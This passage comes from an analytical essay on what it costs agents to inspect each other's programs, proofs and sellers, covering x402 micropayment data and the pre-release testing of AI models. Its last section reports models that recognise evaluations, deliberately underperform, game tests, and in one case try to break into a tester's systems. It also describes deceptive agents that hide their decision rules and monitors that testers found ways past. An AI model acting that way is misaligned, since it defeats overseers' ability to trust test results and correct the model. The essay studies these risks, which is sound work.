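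The proof also requires that both players have something to gain. Fortnow gives an example in which one player can secure a payoff of 1 without reading anything and would get no more by reading. That player does best to act immediately, so the arrangement fails however small the discount is. An agent that always cooperates, in a group of agents that read each other's programs, has the same incentive to skip the inspection.

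Under Fortnow's discount, a chess player who searched every possible continuation would take so long that they would end up with less than one who resigned on the first move. It makes more sense to look a few moves ahead and stop when further search is worth less than the time it takes. An agent inspecting a long program could also stop early, but it would miss some defectors.

How much this matters depends on how much an agent loses by waiting. On a processor that takes a billion steps per second, Fortnow's suggested δ reduces the payoff by 0.1% every second. That might be realistic for an offer that is about to expire. But if Alice loses just the interest, at 5% a year, an hour's delay on $10 million costs her about $57. A faster computer would also reduce this loss, because it takes the same number of steps in less time.

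### Language models that write and read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments suggest that reading a short program is cheap for a language model. The strategies they used averaged 76 lines of code. Twelve models made almost 16,000 predictions in the accuracy tests, and all the experiments together cost less than $50, so each prediction cost less than a third of a cent on average.

The readings that used the least computation were often wrong, however. Mistral Small, an open model, was right only 40% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 80% when it could reason first. Models also made more mistakes about programs that use random numbers.

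In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten rounds. In each round, Kimi K2 wrote a program for each player after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The two programs then played ten turns of the prisoner's dilemma or of a coin-collecting game on a grid, and could read each other's current code while playing. Some players had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to use deception where it helped.

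The programs did the most reading in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied on what the opponent had done, as tit-for-tat does. Cost can't explain this, because reading was free in the game. The models kept reacting to their opponents, and only about 10% of the later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous one. Much of the reading now happened once per new version instead of in every game. An agent could save money the same way if reading had a price.

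Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive players were both stable. In the coin game, pure score maximisers took over. The calculation uses results from real model-written programs, but it doesn't show whether programs that skip inspection would win, because the payoffs include no inspection cost.

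A program can also read another without calling a language model. In a third experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that used keyword searches and similar tools to judge how alike they were. Although the model wrote each program separately, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had just cooperated. These checks take almost no compute, but they would be easy to fool. One deceptive player in the second experiment planned to hide its real decision rule behind harmless-looking function names.

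### Prices for real code

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Tokens that the model writes, including its reasoning, cost more than tokens it reads. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a cheap model, cost 5 cents per million read and 40 cents per million written.

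At those prices, reading a 20,000-token program (very roughly 2,000 lines) once costs 10 cents with the leading model and 0.1 cents with the cheap one. A 2,000-token answer brings the totals to 15 cents and 0.18 cents. If the leading model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the reading and reasoning together cost about $1.35, nearly all of it for the reasoning. An agent that works in steps may also send the whole program to the model again at each step. Over thirty steps, the leading model would read 600,000 tokens, which costs $3 before any discount for repeated text.

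The closest real example of one program inspecting another at scale comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. Their code is often public, so anyone can read it before dealing with them. In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts in simulation, looking for flaws that would let someone take money. This cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two flawed contracts, so it cost an average of $1,738 to find each one.

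The researchers had chosen contracts whose tokens had at least $1,000 available for trading, so an inspection cost at most about 0.12% of the amount available. Among contracts that real attackers had exploited, none of the researchers' measures of complexity correlated meaningfully with how much money an exploit yielded. The yield seemed to depend mainly on how much the contract held. This is some of the best evidence that inspection costs don't have to grow with the stakes, since a contract holding $10 million may be no longer or harder to read than one holding $10,000.

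A clean result was weak evidence of safety, though. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, could exploit only 13 of 20 contracts that attackers had hit after June 2025, a miss rate of 35%. That is well above the one-in-six rate at which trust collapses in Alice's game. Alice shouldn't take 35% as an estimate of her own risk, because newer models are much more capable and accidental flaws may be harder or easier to find than a plan to cheat.

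The table shows how large a deal would have to be to justify each of these prices if gains and losses had the same proportions as Alice's, where inspection breaks even at 20% of the sum invested. The deal sizes are calculated as if each inspection gives the right answer, though the cheap ones are much less likely to.

| Inspection | Cost | Smallest deal that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model reads 20,000 tokens and answers briefly | 0.18 cents | 0.9 cents |
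| Leading model does the same | 15 cents | 75 cents |
| Leading model reasons for 50,000 tokens first | $1.35 | $6.75 |
| GPT-5 agent examines a smart contract | $1.22 | $6.10 |

### Letting the other side prove its honesty

The inspected side can do most of the work by supplying a proof. Finding a proof takes a lot of computation because most attempts fail. If a proof has 20 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, a blind search might have to try 10²⁰ combinations, while checking the finished proof means confirming 20 steps. Good judgement shortens the search enormously, but checking is still much easier.

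Recent AI proofs give a sense of the gap. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write computer-checkable proofs for a university mathematics competition. It solved 10 of the 12 problems using about 1.9 billion tokens. Even at only $5 per million tokens, that would cost $9,500, or $950 per solved problem.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a much bigger example. Over eleven days in August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Anthropic puts the output at about six billion tokens, which would cost $150,000 at $25 per million. Lean and two independent checking programs confirmed the result by applying fixed rules, without using a language model. People had written only the one-line statement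 of the theorem, so a sceptic could read that line, make sure its terms had their usual meaning, and rely on the checking programs for the other 13 million lines.

It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that a proof checker is a small program that people can verify, which makes it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. Alice can therefore accept a proof from Bob even if she has no reason to trust him. The idea dates from the 1990s, when George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which programs come with proofs of their own safety.

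This could make a big difference for small deals. Suppose Bob's program makes a million 10-cent deals, with the same proportions as Alice's. An inspection is then worth at most 2 cents to each partner, so a 15-cent reading by a leading model costs too much and the deals don't happen. If Bob spends $10,000 on a proof, he adds 1 cent to his costs per deal. If a partner can then check the proof for a tenth of a cent, dealing with Bob becomes worthwhile. Bob also gains, because his share of the profit is 2.5 cents per deal. In Alice's original $100,000 deal, the company would gain nothing from a proof, because her $7,000 test is already below the break-even cost.

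Alice still has to run the checker, and however little effort that takes, she gains slightly by skipping it. If everyone skipped it, a defector could attach nonsense to its program and nobody would notice.

Until recently, proofs about ordinary software were too expensive for most uses. They historically took years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Checking that much text takes some computing even when the checker only applies fixed rules, but a partner would need to do it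 only once per version.

These proofs show that a program won't crash under certain conditions, but a program that meets them could still take Alice's money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 points at which test programs feed data into the libraries. They apply to the compiled programs on inputs under 64 MB, within a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system.

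Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. A checked proof covers only its model of the program and its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. "Pay Alice half the profit" is fairly easy to specify. "Invest her money prudently" is harder, and good behaviour for a language model that makes its own decisions is harder still. But Bob could put a small conventional program between the language model and the bank account, and prove that this program sends money only to Alice or to investments on an approved list. This would protect Alice from simple theft, though not from bad investments.

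### Cheaper tokens and longer inspections

Inspection is getting cheaper by one measure. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, so the same computing budget could produce about 3.4 times as many successes as six months earlier. They also expected the price of tokens from models of a given ability to keep falling.

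But the 70.2% covers only searches in which the agent found something. Most of the $3,476 went on contracts where it found nothing, and a search like that has no natural end. Alice has the same problem when she inspects an honest partner, which is the usual case in a healthy market. There is nothing to find, so she has to decide when she has looked hard enough. Cheaper tokens may lead her to look for longer instead of spending less. A proof avoids this problem because the checker finishes with a definite yes or no.

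Agents already differ in how much work they choose to do. Dolezal (2026), in *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*, compared two coding agents on the same 49 changes to an open-source project. The estimated cost was $44.00 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $27.29 with GPT 6.1 Sol, or about 90 and 56 cents per change. The whole difference came from the larger changes. Each agent chose how to work through the code and how much to check. An agent inspecting another program faces a similar choice, although these agents were writing code rather than judging someone else's.

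Rising spending per task isn't in itself evidence that inspection costs are becoming a barrier. The Fermat proof was expensive because it was much more ambitious than a quick reading, and a quick reading can still be bought. If Alice spends more because she has more to protect, the extra inspection is worth the money to her.

The barrier rises only if the old, cheap inspection stops being good enough. This could happen just because AI makes code cheap to write and programs grow longer. If tokens became ten times cheaper while the typical program grew from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens, reading it would still cost 10 cents with the leading model. Partners with more to steal might also put more effort into hiding their plans. The smart-contract figures provide little evidence about such hiding, since they come from searches for mistakes that developers had no reason to hide.

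## Machine payments of a few cents

The prices in the last section matter most where deals are so small that a few cents decide the outcome. Software already makes such deals through x402, a protocol for paying on the web without an account, a card or a person's approval. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced it in May 2025. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which, according to Visa, the web's engineers reserved in 1997 for when online payment became routine. Cards never made tiny payments practical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a standard US card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a 1-cent payment would be about thirty times the payment.

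*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) uses the example of an agent that buys weather data for 1 cent. The purchase works like this:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the data, as a browser asks for a web page.
2. The server replies with code 402, its price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer 1 cent in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and repeats its request with the signature attached.
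4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a third party that checks whether the payment is good.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain (a public ledger) and pays the network fee.
6. The server sends the data with a receipt.

The whole exchange takes two rounds of messages, according to Polygon, which runs facilitators of its own.

The agent pays before it sees the goods, which puts it in Alice's position. A dishonest seller can take the cent and send nothing, or send an invented forecast. The facilitator doesn't protect the agent from this, because it checks the buyer's payment on the seller's behalf. Figment's *x402 Facilitator*, a guide for sellers, tells them to have each payment verified before they do any work.

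### A purchase for 5 cents

Suppose an agent pays 5 cents for data worth 7 cents to it. It gains 2 cents (G) if the seller delivers and loses 5 cents (L) if the seller cheats. Alice's formula GL/(G + L) gives a break-even inspection cost of 10/7, or about 1.43 cents. If an inspection costs 2 cents, the seller would have to cheat 40% of the time for the inspection to be worth buying. At that rate the agent loses an average of 0.8 cents per purchase, so it does better to buy nothing.

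If the stakes are 10,000 times larger, the agent pays $500 for something worth $700, and the inspection still costs 2 cents. The seller then cheats 0.004% of the time, and the agent keeps all but 3 cents of its $200 gain.

| Price of purchase | Cost of inspection | How often the seller cheats | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.18 cents | 3.6% | 1.75 of 2 cents |
| 5 cents | 2 cents | – | No deal |
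| $500 | 2 cents | 0.004% | $199.97 of $200 |
| $500 | $1.22 | 0.24% | $198.29 of $200 |
| $500 | $200 | – | No deal |

Two cents wouldn't buy a very thorough inspection of a $500 seller, so the fourth row uses $1.22, the price of the smart-contract examinations in the last section. The agent still keeps over 99% of its gain. In the last row, the inspection cost rises in proportion to the stakes, and the deal fails again.

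The table assumes that the agent can inspect the seller, but an x402 seller's program usually runs on the seller's own server, where a buyer can't read it. The agent could make a test purchase, but that costs 5 cents, and a seller might fill the first order honestly and cheat later. A free trial run would help, but *x402 Leads the Market for Agents* (2026) finds that almost none of the 124 providers it covers lets an agent rehearse a payment. An agent that expects to buy from the same seller hundreds of times can spread the cost of a test over all those purchases.

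### How many payments there are

The most quoted count comes from the analytics firm Chainalysis. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the firm found over 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, by the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

Other counts cover different periods and blockchains. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base over 280 days. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, gives figures from the analytics firm TRM Labs for three blockchains. Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, excluded payments that looked like tests or wash trading (people trading with themselves to inflate activity).

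| Source | Period | What it counts | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | Mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Base | Over 138 million | – | – |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base, listed facilitators only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon, known facilitators only | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
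| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | x402, without identified wash and test activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

Visa's totals imply an average payment of 14 cents, though Visa describes the average as "a fraction of a cent". It describes the average for a newer protocol, MPP, the same way, but MPP's early totals of about $25,000 over 115,000 payments imply 22 cents. The description fits the median payment much better. In August 2026 the median for payments of this type was 0.6 cents on Base and 1 cent on Polygon, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). A few large payments pull the average up. The average has been falling, and the newsletter Cryptopolitan put it at just under 4 cents in mid-August.

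None of these counts is exact, because an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised by signature. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats its own count as an upper limit. When Ling and colleagues narrowed their data from all such transfers to those that went through listed facilitators, the number of transfers fell only from 140.3 million to 136.7 million, but their value fell from $772 million to $44 million. Bitquery put all transfers of this type on five blockchains at $2.59 billion for August 2026, and traced 88% of that to a single contract that moves money between blockchains.

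### Wallets that pay themselves

Ling and colleagues provide the most useful data for this question because they sorted the payments by whether the money reached anyone other than the buyer. This distinction matters because a buyer that owns the seller has no reason to inspect it.

| Type of payment | What the record shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money circulates in a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
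| Internal | Payer and payee belong to one group of linked wallets, usually with a common funder | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside any group that includes the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' original funder. Public rankings favor services that receive more payments, and the facilitators pay the network fees, so inflating the count costs a service almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each.

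Internal payments could still reflect real demand, because a company that manages wallets for many customers would also fund them from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for the size of the independent economy. They could trace only $187,861 to services named in the main public catalogue, but the record allows for at most $20.3 million. Only 474 of the catalogue's 910 hosts on Base still requested payment when the researchers contacted them.

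The other analyses also find little independent trade. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half the value, $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of AI agents. This estimate may be too low, because the test treats a wallet that always pays the same price as an ordinary script, and many agents may buy only one thing. Bitquery found that two repeating loops made up 83% of what it classed as agent payments. In one, a single wallet had paid a single seller about 0.7 cents three times a second for 52 days.

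About 85% of the payments in the largest study provide no evidence on whether inspection costs prevent trade between strangers. The remaining 15% still amount to 20.5 million payments, or about 73,000 a day, so many tiny deals do take place, though far fewer than the headlines suggest.

### Where the money is

Payments above $1 accounted for 95% of the value moving through x402, according to an earlier Chainalysis analysis from June 2026 that Roy reports in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

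This fits the other figures. If 87% of the 136.7 million payments in Ling and colleagues' data were below 10 cents, those payments came to less than $11.9 million, or 27% of the total value. If they averaged 1 cent, they made up less than 3%. Bitquery likewise found that a few large payments made up most of the value on Base.

Each side of the dispute can therefore cite the same protocol. If other payments have the same proportions as the 5-cent purchase, an inspection can cost at most 29% of the price. For the median payment on Base, that limit is 0.17 cents, slightly less than the cheapest model reading in the last section, so inspection costs look decisive when every payment counts equally. They look minor when payments are weighted by value, since a $1 payment could support an inspection of up to 29 cents, enough for a short reading by a leading model.

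The amounts spent are weaker evidence than they look, because it's unclear how much of the money agents spend. More than half the value in Ling and colleagues' data is fictitious. Hodge and Bitquery can't settle the question, because both use payment size to decide which payments come from agents. Hodge's broader test includes only payers whose payments average less than a dollar, so an agent that made a $500 purchase would probably count as something else. Visa also points out that when agents book flights or manage subscriptions for people, ordinary card networks can easily handle the payments. Many of the high-stakes purchases that matter to the low-cost view therefore never appear in x402 data.

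### What agents rely on instead of inspection

If inspecting a seller costs more than it's worth, an agent can still limit its losses in other ways, most simply with a spending cap. Grigera Naón reports that developers typically put an allowance in an agent's wallet and let the agent spend it without further approval. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a small food business owner gives an agent $400 to run an advertising campaign. Amazon's payment service for agents includes a limit per session, according to BlockEden.xyz.

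With a $10 cap on 5-cent purchases, the owner loses at most $10, even if all 200 sellers cheat. The cap doesn't help the agent tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, and the break-even cost of inspecting each one is still 1.43 cents. But it does address one danger of selecting programs by their earnings. A program that became popular because it skips inspection on tiny deals can't make a million-dollar deal without inspection if its wallet holds only $10.

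Facilitators are in a better position than buyers to inspect sellers, because one inspection could serve thousands of buyers. Twenty wallets with the same funder relay nine out of ten of the payments that Bitquery counted on Base. But facilitators have little money for inspections. Bitquery estimates that network fees alone take about a fifth of a typical agent payment, and most facilitators charge nothing. Buyers would also have to trust the facilitator. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* warns that a buyer cannot verify that the facilitator is working correctly, and it describes an attack in which the buyer pays but receives no service.

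Reputation works only if sellers stay in business, because a seller that plans to disappear has no future business to lose. Of the 80,642 sellers that took a payment on Base in July 2026, fewer than 6% took another in August, and nine in ten of August's sellers were new. But among sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still trading a month later. An agent could do reasonably well by buying only from sellers with a long record, but this would shut out honest newcomers. Hodge argues that agents still lack a reputation system they can check for themselves, and notes that most agents don't use the public registries in which an owner can claim an agent.

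On Base, larger purchases can go through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the seller delivers. In August, buyers got refunds on 70 of about 168,400 completed escrow payments, or 4 in 10,000. If sellers cheated that rarely on 5-cent purchases, an inspection would save the buyer 0.002 cents on average, and almost nobody should pay for one. But most of the escrow payments went through a processor whose transactions averaged about $32, so the rate may be different for tiny payments. Refunds may also undercount cheating, because an agent might not notice that it had bought an invented forecast. More generally, Visa sees no settled way to reverse an automated payment that went wrong.

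Finally, an agent can refuse the deal and do the work itself or go without. Tomašev and colleagues include this choice in their framework for delegation. Below their "complexity floor", negotiating, contracting and verifying could cost more than the task is worth, so the task may be executed without the full delegation procedure.

A low price alone doesn't put a task below this floor. Tomašev and colleagues reserve the shortcut for tasks with low criticality, high certainty and short duration, and a 5-cent price quote that guides a $10,000 trade is critical. If false data would do $1 of damage on top of the lost 5 cents, L rises to $1.05, but the break-even inspection cost rises only from 1.43 to 1.96 cents, because an inspection can't be worth more than the 2 cents the agent hopes to gain. A 2-cent inspection still costs more than it's worth, so the agent should do without the data. If the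 trade depends on the data, G is much larger than 2 cents and the inspection is easily worthwhile.

Another of their recommendations could increase the number of tasks near the floor. They suggest splitting any task whose result is too difficult or expensive to verify until each part is easy to check, for example with an automated test. This creates more, smaller tasks, each with its own overhead.

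### Agents that don't compare offers

Inspection costs can explain careless buying only if agents buy carefully when those costs are low. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, that allows a partial test of this. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. It was told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. The customer's score was the value of a suitable order minus the price paid, so asking more businesses did not lower it.

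Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses their searches returned, no matter how many there were. The exception, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, contacted all of them but didn't get better results. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

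The agents also strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, so a fast reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents took the first acceptable offer without really comparing. The size of this effect should be interpreted with some caution. A related test of search-result order used three identical businesses. If the offers were identical too, taking the first one did the customer no harm. The losses from longer lists are better evidence that the agents chose badly.

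These models are old, but studies from 2026 found similar behavior. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose among tools by reading the providers' descriptions. They gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise. When two descriptions were identical, the tool listed first had a share of selections about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude preferred the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers. *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a test for this bias before drawing any conclusions about the model's preferences.

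An agent that accepts the first offer when comparison is free isn't doing so to save money. Nor were the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, which read each other less over time although reading was free. So if agents on x402 turn out to buy without checking, the price of checking may not be the reason. Better training, or a few lines of code that make them wait for three offers, might change their behaviour at almost no cost.

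### Whether careless agents are spreading

No published evidence shows agents that skip inspection displacing agents that inspect. The blockchain records who paid whom, when and how much, but not whether the buyer inspected the seller first or, as Ling and colleagues point out, whether the seller delivered. Magentic Marketplace can't provide this evidence either, because its agents didn't learn from earlier deals and nobody copied the most successful agents.

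Chainalysis found that the median gap between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The change may only mean that developers now fund a wallet when they're ready to use it, not that they've become more careless, since 18 minutes is plenty of time for one program to read another. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. If developers keep funding nearly all their agents, they aren't dropping many of them, although they could still be replacing the software behind a wallet.

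The closest thing to a natural experiment came on 1 January 2026, when the largest facilitator on Base began charging for each payment. The number of payments then went into its longest steep decline. This fits the selection results, which predict that a small cost per deal decides which activity survives, but Ling and colleagues couldn't separate the fee's effect from that of several large operators shutting down their fleets of wallets at about the same time. Most of the payments that disappeared had also been going to wallets linked to the payer, so there was no stranger to inspect.

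## Testing a powerful model before trusting it with much

A company that releases a leading AI model makes one high-stakes decision, rather than many small ones like a million 5-cent purchases. Huge numbers of people may use the model, and some will give it access to their money, code or records. The developer makes a profit (G) if the model behaves well, but the harm (L) could be many times larger if it behaves well only during tests. A model that does so is a defector, whether somebody designed it to cheat or it learned the wrong goals in training.

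### What the tests cost

Published accounts of these tests give more detail on time and staff than on money. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. METR had access for 10 business days, used five tasks and worked unpaid. METR's *Updates* describe two other exercises, in which testers looked for weaknesses in the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

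If a person-week costs $10,000 including overheads (an assumed figure), the two exercises cost about $30,000 and $60,000 in staff time. A team of 20 testing one model for two weeks would cost $400,000. These figures understate the full cost because they exclude computing, including the many free tokens METR uses, although it accepts no money from AI companies. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, which have to cover all its work.

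Developers rarely publish the profit from a single model, so this example assumes a release is worth a round $1 billion. The $400,000 test would cost 0.04% of that, and METR's entire $71 million would be about 7%. If gains and losses had the same proportions as Alice's, a perfect test would be worth buying at any price below $800 million.

The price was low partly because the question was narrow. METR assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but not the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intends. Anthropic ran many more tests itself. The model's *System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the model's behaviour as an agent, among other things. In it, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

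A developer may also test too little because other people would suffer much of the harm. Suppose a $1 million test would reliably reveal a defector that could do $10 billion of damage. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the test would be worth buying if the chance of defection exceeded 0.01%. If the developer had to pay for only 5% of the damage, the chance would have to exceed 0.2%.

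### Whether the model can recognise a test

Alice's test assumed, as Kovařík and colleagues do, that Bobble's assistant can't tell a test from a real deal, or can't act on the difference. Leading AI models may be harder to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports signs from pre-release tests that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models recognised evaluations, and others in which models deliberately did worse on them.

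A test can still be accurate when a model often suspects it is being tested, as long as the model is equally suspicious in real use. A defector that cheats exactly when it doesn't suspect a test, and suspects one in 96% of both tests and real deals, cheats in 4% of each, so the test measures its behaviour correctly. If it still suspects 96% of tests but only 10% of real deals, it cheats in 90% of those deals, and the test understates the problem more than twentyfold.

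Even this defector would probably cheat at least once if the testers tried enough different situations. If it had a 4% chance of cheating in each of 100 independent tests, it would have a 98% chance of cheating in at least one. A defector that waits for a rare and very large opportunity is harder to catch, because testers would have to fake such an opportunity convincingly.

Training could also produce a model that only looks good on tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them.

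Models also cheat on tests of ability, which makes their scores hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases, even after several rounds of improvement. One attempt to cheat set off a security alert. AISI had misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

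Testing doesn't necessarily get easier as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The loss that a cheap test leaves behind

When the cost of a test was fixed, Alice's loss didn't grow with the stakes, because Bobble took her tests into account when choosing how often to cheat. A model that acquired bad goals by accident made no such choice, so the chance that it is a defector doesn't fall as the stakes rise.

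Call that chance q, and let m be the share of defectors that the test misses. A developer that releases every model that passes then has an expected loss of

q × m × L.

With q at 1% and m at 20%, this loss is 0.2% of L, or $200,000 if a defector could do $100 million of damage and $20 million if it could do $10 billion. The price of the test doesn't appear in the formula, so making the test free would not reduce the loss.

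Buying more tests helps only with defectors that don't recognise them. Suppose 10% of defectors recognise every test and behave well, while each test independently misses 20% of the others. One test misses 28% of all defectors, two miss 13.6% and three miss 10.7%, but more tests can never bring the share missed below 10%. If each test costs $1 million, a developer that releases whatever passes should keep buying tests until the next one would prevent less than $1 million of expected damage.

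| | L = $10 billion | L = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to buy | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of tests | $3 million | $6 million |
| Defectors missed | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Expected loss from missed defectors | $10.7 million | $1.0 billion |

When the stakes rise a hundredfold, spending on tests only doubles, so the low-cost view is right here if it is a claim about the testing bill. But the expected loss rises more than ninetyfold. If an honest model would earn the developer $1 billion, the developer's expected profit before losses is $990 million, slightly less than the expected loss in the second column. The developer would do better not to release the model, even if tests were free.

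These results depend heavily on q and on the share of defectors that recognise every test, assumed here to be 10%. Nobody knows either number for real models. If no defector could recognise a test, six tests would miss only 0.0064% of them, and the expected loss in the second column would be $640,000.

### When one side pays to hide

So far the other side has been unable to change the price of inspection. Now suppose a defector can spend money on hiding its plans, and the inspector can spend money on finding them. The prize V is what each side gains by succeeding instead of failing. Let x be the spending on hiding and y the spending on finding, and let each side's chance of success be its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

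The finder's expected profit is Vy/(x + y) − y, and the hider's is Vx/(x + y) − x. One more dollar spent on finding raises the finder's chance of success by x/(x + y)², while one more spent on hiding raises the hider's by y/(x + y)². Each side keeps spending until its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, so

Vx/(x + y)² = 1 and Vy/(x + y)² = 1.

Both can be true only if x and y are equal. Substituting x for y gives V/(4x) = 1, so each side spends V/4. Each wins half the time, and together they spend half the prize's value. Each side spends $25,000 when the prize is $100,000 and $2.5 million when it is $10 million. Inspection spending therefore remains the same share of the stakes as the stakes grow.

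The two sides usually have different amounts to gain. If success is worth F to the finder and H to the hider, the same steps give:

- spending on finding = F²H/(F + H)²
- spending on hiding = FH²/(F + H)²

The finder succeeds with probability F/(F + H).

Alice's case needs one adjustment, because she doesn't know whether Bobble is dishonest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is. A successful inspection would then save her $100,000 only one time in ten, so F is $10,000, while a dishonest Bobble has $150,000 to gain. Alice spends $586 on inspection, a dishonest Bobble spends $8,789 on hiding, and she catches a dishonest Bobble only 6.25% of the time. Inspecting therefore raises her expected profit by only $39.

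If everything is 100 times bigger, she spends $58,600, a dishonest Bobble spends $878,900, and she still catches it 6.25% of the time. Higher stakes made the cost of the test negligible when its price was fixed, but here they give her no advantage. Her spending is still a small burden, at under 1% of the sum invested. Her main problem is that a dishonest Bobble has much more to gain and outspends her 15 to one.

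Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily help either. If it makes hiding and finding cheaper by the same factor, both sides buy more and spend the same amount as before. Alice gains only if finding improves faster than hiding. With equal prizes, if a dollar spent on finding were as effective as ten dollars spent on hiding, each side would spend 8.3% of V and the finder would succeed 91% of the time.

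It isn't clear how well this contest describes the testing of AI models. One or two people working for three weeks cost far less than a quarter of any plausible prize. Hiding may also cost nothing, because ordinary training may happen to teach a model to recognise tests. In that case, no opponent spends more on hiding when the stakes rise or when inspectors spend more. The contest fits better when a company or criminal group deliberately builds an agent to pass inspection and then steal.

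### Partners that want to be inspected

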